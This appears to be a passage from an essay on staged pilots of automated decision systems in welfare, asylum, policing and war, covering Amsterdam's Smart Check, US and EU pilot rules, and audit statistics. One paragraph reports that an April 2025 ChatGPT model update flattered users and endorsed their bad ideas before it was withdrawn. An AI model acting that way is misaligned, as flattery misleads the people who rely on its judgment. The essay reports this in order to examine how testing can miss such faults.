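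Researchers also stage the work within each phase, partly because of a disastrous drug trial in London in 2006. Researchers there gave six men an experimental antibody at intervals of about ten minutes, so all six had received it before the first fell ill. All of them needed intensive care. Researchers testing a risky new drug now normally treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next.

A software company may send an update to 1 per cent of its users, watch for crashes and complaints, and reverse the update if something breaks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A small first release would have caught that fault, because crashes are easy to notice.

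This kind of test can miss less obvious faults. In April 2025 OpenAI tried a new version of the model behind ChatGPT on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's own account, acknowledges the mistake. The trial missed the flattery because it measured whether users were pleased, and people tend to like being flattered.

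AI laboratories sometimes give a powerful model only to chosen partners. OpenAI worried about misuse of its language model GPT-2, so in 2019 it released the model in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, but not to the public.

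| | Who goes first | What the organisers look for | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Volunteers who have given consent | Harm to each participant, and results against a comparison group | The researchers, the ethics committee and the regulator |
| Gradual software release | A small share of users, often without their knowledge | Crashes, complaints and changes in use | The company |
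| Restricted release of AI models | Chosen partners | Misuse, dangerous abilities and usefulness | The laboratory |

The laboratories' partners are well placed to complain, because their engineers can recognise a fault and they have direct contact with the people who built the model. But the people affected by what the partners do are usually not part of the trial. If a bank has early access, a customer who loses a loan because of the model's mistake probably doesn't know that a trial is going on.

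The clinical model is the best fit for decisions about liberty or income, because researchers examine every participant whether or not anyone complains. Clinical trials do not always start with powerful people, though. Healthy volunteers are paid, and many need the money. The trial's procedures provide most of their protection, and an agency could set up similar procedures for asylum seekers or prisoners.

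### Who should go first

American research ethics has dealt with this question since the 1970s. From 1932 to 1972, government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, watched syphilis progress in about 400 Black men without treating it. The scandal led to the *Belmont Report* (1979), in which a national commission set out three principles for research on people. One of them, justice, concerns who bears the risks. Under it, researchers should not choose welfare patients, ethnic minorities or people in institutions merely because of "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". The commission also proposed choosing adults before children, and including prisoners only on certain conditions, if at all.

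This principle does not rule out every first use on people with little recourse. Germany's dialect software is meant for a problem that hardly arises for anyone except asylum seekers, so the problem itself is the reason for choosing them. It is harder to justify training a general speech model on prisoners' calls just because the recordings are available.

By 1972, officials at the Food and Drug Administration estimated that drug companies tested more than 90 per cent of new drugs on prisoners first. Since 1978, federal rules have let the health department fund only a few kinds of research on prisoners, such as studies of imprisonment and of treatments likely to help the participants. The risks must be ones that free volunteers would accept, parole boards may not consider participation, and the board that reviews the study must include a prisoner or somebody who can represent prisoners.

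These rules apply to research, which they define as a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge. They therefore do not cover a prison that starts using an untested risk score and records nothing about its accuracy, but a prison that adds a comparison group and plans to publish may need a review board's approval. This gives officials who want to avoid delay a reason to learn as little as possible about the systems they use. Federal rules also exempt many studies of public benefit programmes.

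In 2002 the United Nations refugee agency began scanning the irises of Afghans returning from Pakistan to stop anyone from collecting a repatriation grant twice. A family could lose its grant because of a false match and would have had great trouble proving the machine wrong. The political scientist Katja Lindskov Jacobsen treats the project as an experiment in *The Politics of Humanitarian Technology* (2015). *Do no harm* (2017), which she wrote with Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Sean Martin McDonald, distinguishes managing an existing danger from introducing a new one. An emergency can justify taking risks to get food to people, but it's a weaker justification for introducing a new risk that they will be denied food.

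Keeping vulnerable people out of early stages can also harm them. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration advised companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from early drug trials, and it reversed this advice only in 1993. The advice was meant to protect unborn children, but it left doctors with less evidence about how drugs affected women. The first large trials of Covid-19 vaccines also excluded pregnant women. When vaccination began in December 2020, pregnant nurses had almost no trial data to help them decide whether to get vaccinated, although the disease turned out to be especially dangerous for them. The Home Office would leave a similar gap if it tested facial age estimation only on British shoppers, because the software's largest known errors are for young people from Sub-Saharan Africa.

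The objection is right about data, because somebody has to test a system on asylum seekers before relying on it to judge them. But an agency can run the software on their cases without exposing them to its errors if it keeps the results from the staff who decide. The objection about benefits is stronger for some systems than for others. A villager in Togo who was left out of the phone-based payments lost money, whereas an immigrant loses little if an agency delays a score that predicts whether she will abscond. She might gain from the score if officers' own guesses are worse, which the same kind of test could show.

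### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed most of this advice when it built a model to check welfare applications, and the model still failed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using city documents and interviews with people on both sides.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people at home, and more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found real problems. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

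Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It used a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports points out that more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

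In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council's objections led the city to use fewer facts and to drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's input valuable, but the council had no power to stop the project.

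The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of every group. By this measure the first version was unfair, since it wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. However, 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. By that second measure, an official could have called the same model biased against the Dutch.

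The team then gave less weight in training to problem applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse for applications without problems. This removed nearly all the difference between the two groups. In the city's internal tests the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

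The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It led to more investigations than before, but these were hardly more likely to find a problem. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction.

| | Consequences for applicants | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Yes | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | No | Men, non-Dutch nationals and especially people with non-Western nationality |
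| Reweighted model, on past applications | No | Men and parents |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Yes | Women, Dutch nationals and parents |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging people was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of men, it would have wrongly flagged about 146 women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time.

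The city may also have lacked a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center's article reports that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, states that an enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation. If officers did not independently screen the unflagged applications too, the city could not tell how many problems the model missed or how caseworkers would have done on the same files.

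Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

Several things made stopping easier than it was in Michigan or Australia. The city had asked beforehand whether the model was fair and whether it was better than caseworkers, and it had measured the caseworkers' errors, so it could tell when the answers were no. Its own staff had built Smart Check for about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, so there was no large supplier contract to end. The city also had no stream of repayments to lose, and everyone involved remembered the childcare benefit affair. The decision belonged to a politician who had to defend it in public, not to the team that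 had spent years on the model.

The process still had gaps. City council members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. In October 2023, between the pilot and its cancellation, the city's executive promised the city's audit office that it would approve high-risk algorithms itself in future and look for ways to tell citizens personally when one plays a part in a decision (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023)).

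Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, reasonably objects that the city went back to caseworkers after measuring their bias against women and Dutch nationals. The city has also postponed a promised report on that bias several times. A comparison group can show that the old method is bad too, in which case abandoning the software still leaves the old method to fix.

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student grants agency used a simple set of rules to decide which students to check for misuse of grants. It scored more than 350,000 students, but the first bias audit didn't take place until 2023. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the rules contributed to indirect discrimination. To do the audit, the auditors needed figures from the national statistics office on where students' families came from.

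### Pilots without safeguards in the United States

In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget exempts federal agencies' pilots of high-impact AI from the usual safeguards, such as testing and appeals, on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it. People must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also apply the usual safeguards where practicable.

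Some exemption is sensible, because an agency can't report a system's real-world performance before anyone has tried it. But the memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months, and the agency that wants to run the pilot has its own official certify it. The memorandum also doesn't require a comparison group or a result at which the agency would stop the pilot. OMB's separate reporting guidance defines a pilot circularly, as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity".

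Friedler (2026) finds that the memorandum kept most of the structure of its predecessor from the Biden administration. The new version removed the duties to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let people opt out of such decisions. Under the exemption, people in a pilot may therefore get notice and a choice that the rules no longer require once the system is in full use.

ICE's licence-plate reader shows how an agency can use the pilot label. The July 2026 inventory lists the tool as a pilot again. MeriTalk reports that early that year the Department of Homeland Security said the tool's independent evaluation and impact assessment were unfinished, and that the department had not developed a fail-safe. Without the pilot label, ICE would normally have had to finish this work or stop using the tool. FedScoop reports that ICE gave no reason for the change, and that the deleted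 entries about safeguards had all read "in progress".

ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, in which case it could easily publish the number of cameras and the trial's end date. Drivers can hardly opt out of a camera's view, so the words "when possible" excuse ICE from offering them the choice. OMB's memorandum presumes that tracking private vehicles over time in public places is high-impact. *Cameras Built to Catch Criminals Are Helping ICE Hunt Immigrants* (Brown, 2026) reports that immigration agents have used licence-plate cameras to identify people to deport, though it isn't clear that this was the same tool.

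### Consent in the European Union

Under Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who wants to test most kinds of high-risk system on real people before putting it into service must send a plan to a national regulator and get approval, although in some countries 30 days without an answer counts as approval. The test can last up to six months and may be extended by six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The tester must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

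Police forces can test an AI system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on those people, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. This is a good rule, because in practice it limits the police to tests without consequences. But tests of policing, migration and border systems go into the closed part of the EU register, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether the police follow the rule.

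Consent works less well for welfare and asylum than for medicine. An applicant who needs money for rent may agree because she fears that refusing will count against her. Consent can also bias the sample. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 applicants are committing fraud, and 80 per cent of the honest applicants agree to take part but only 20 per cent of the others do. The test would include 776 honest people and six who are committing fraud, so the agency would learn how often the program wrongly flags honest people but almost nothing about how much fraud it catches. A test on past applications, like Amsterdam's, could help measure that.

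### Six requirements

The record of these systems suggests six things that an early stage needs before anyone can treat it as evidence of safety.

1. Notice. People should learn that software contributed to a decision, and what it contributed, in time to dispute it. Asylum applicants who never hear about a flag cannot report that it was wrong. Where early notice would help someone destroy evidence, the agency can give it when the investigation ends.
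2. A funded appeal. The project's budget should pay for independent advice and a quick hearing, and should grow with the number of adverse decisions. In Michigan, lawyers ran out of capacity just when wrong fraud findings were most common.
3. A random audit. Auditors should draw cases from everyone who applied, including people whom the software did not flag and people who gave up. Fifty-nine files are usually enough to find at least one error if 5 per cent of decisions are wrong.
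4. A comparison group. The agency needs to know how the old method would have treated similar people in the same months. Researchers could measure the damage in Indiana because some counties kept their caseworkers.
5. Stopping rules set beforehand. Officials who choose the standard after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the system meets. In Michigan, even wrong fraud findings counted as successes.
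6. An independent decision to expand. Somebody who gains nothing from the system should decide whether it goes further, and should have the power to refuse.

The sixth requirement matters most when the organisation already knows about the errors, as with Robodebt and reportedly with Lavender. Responsibility can also be so unclear that nobody is in a position to refuse. *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) found that the migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

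An agency that can afford only two of the six should probably choose the random audit and the independent decision, because they work even when the people affected know nothing about the software. Notice and appeal are still worth paying for, because they let a wronged person get a remedy, and people who appeal sometimes point out a kind of error that no auditor thought to look for.

An agency must repeat the exercise when it moves to a different group, because the old results may not transfer.

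### The size of one stage

Suppose a benefits office makes 2,000 decisions a month and gets 4 per cent of them harmfully wrong. It wants to try a program that helps staff decide faster. For six weeks it randomly assigns every new case to staff with the program or staff without it, with 1,500 cases in each group. Auditors who don't know which cases involved the program check all 3,000.

If the program makes no difference, the auditors should find about 60 harmful errors in each group. The office agrees in advance to expand only if the program's group has at most ten more errors than the other. A program that raised the error rate to 6 per cent would pass this test about 5 per cent of the time, while one that left the rate unchanged would pass about 84 per cent of the time.

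This rule requires the office to show that the program is safe enough. Many pilots are instead expanded unless they show a statistically significant increase in errors, so a harmful program is more likely to pass if the sample is small. With 100 cases in each group, the test would miss a rise in the error rate from 4 to 6 per cent more than four times in five, and a manager could truthfully report that the pilot had found no significant harm.

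The office also needs a rule for stopping early, such as stopping if the auditors find 35 or more harmful errors in the first 500 cases decided with the program. If the true rate were still 4 per cent, this would happen by chance in about one test in a thousand. If the program had doubled the rate to 8 per cent, the office would stop about four times in five. It should also fix the number of checks in advance. When there is no real difference, a researcher who looks at the data five times, and stops whenever a difference passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, will wrongly find one about 14 per cent of the time.

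Even 3,000 cases provide little information about small groups. If 5 per cent of claimants need an interpreter, about 75 of them will be in the program's group, and the auditors would expect three harmful errors among them. Finding six could easily be due to chance. The office would have to add more cases from people who need interpreters, or not use the program for them until it had run a separate test.

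### Cost, delay and secrecy

At two hours a file, this audit would take 6,000 hours, or about four auditors working for a year. At £40 an hour, it would cost £240,000. A national ministry can afford that for a program that affects people's main income, but a small council can't afford one for every tool it buys. Councils that use the same program could share one large audit and each check a smaller local sample. The audit may be worth the money, since it costs far less than the compensation for a scandal like Robodebt.

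Delay can hurt people too. In clinics with 10,000 visits a month, an assistant as good as Penda Health's would prevent more than 500 diagnostic errors a month, so a six-month delay would mean more than 3,000 avoidable errors. That is a good reason to run trials quickly and to end a stage early when the benefit is obvious, but a weak reason to skip trials, because nobody knew how good the assistant was until doctors had compared it with ordinary care. Trials can be quick even in an emergency worse than most asylum backlogs. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in July 2020, enrolled more than 40,000 people and had a clear result by November.

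Agencies that deal with smugglers or fraudsters also have real reasons for secrecy. Amsterdam published the kinds of data Smart Check used, but a border agency might not want to do the same. The agency could still give auditors full access and publish only the numbers of cases, errors and successful appeals. London's police already release similar figures for their facial recognition cameras, and a wanted person learns very little from them about how to avoid being recognized.

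Armies are the hardest case because they can't warn people that a program has marked them as targets, and no commander would assign air strikes at random. But they can test a program on past cases in which they later learned who someone was, and let an inspector from outside the chain of command sample current approvals. If the officers who described Lavender are right, the Israeli army found time for a random check early in a war, but its own commanders then decided what to do with the result.
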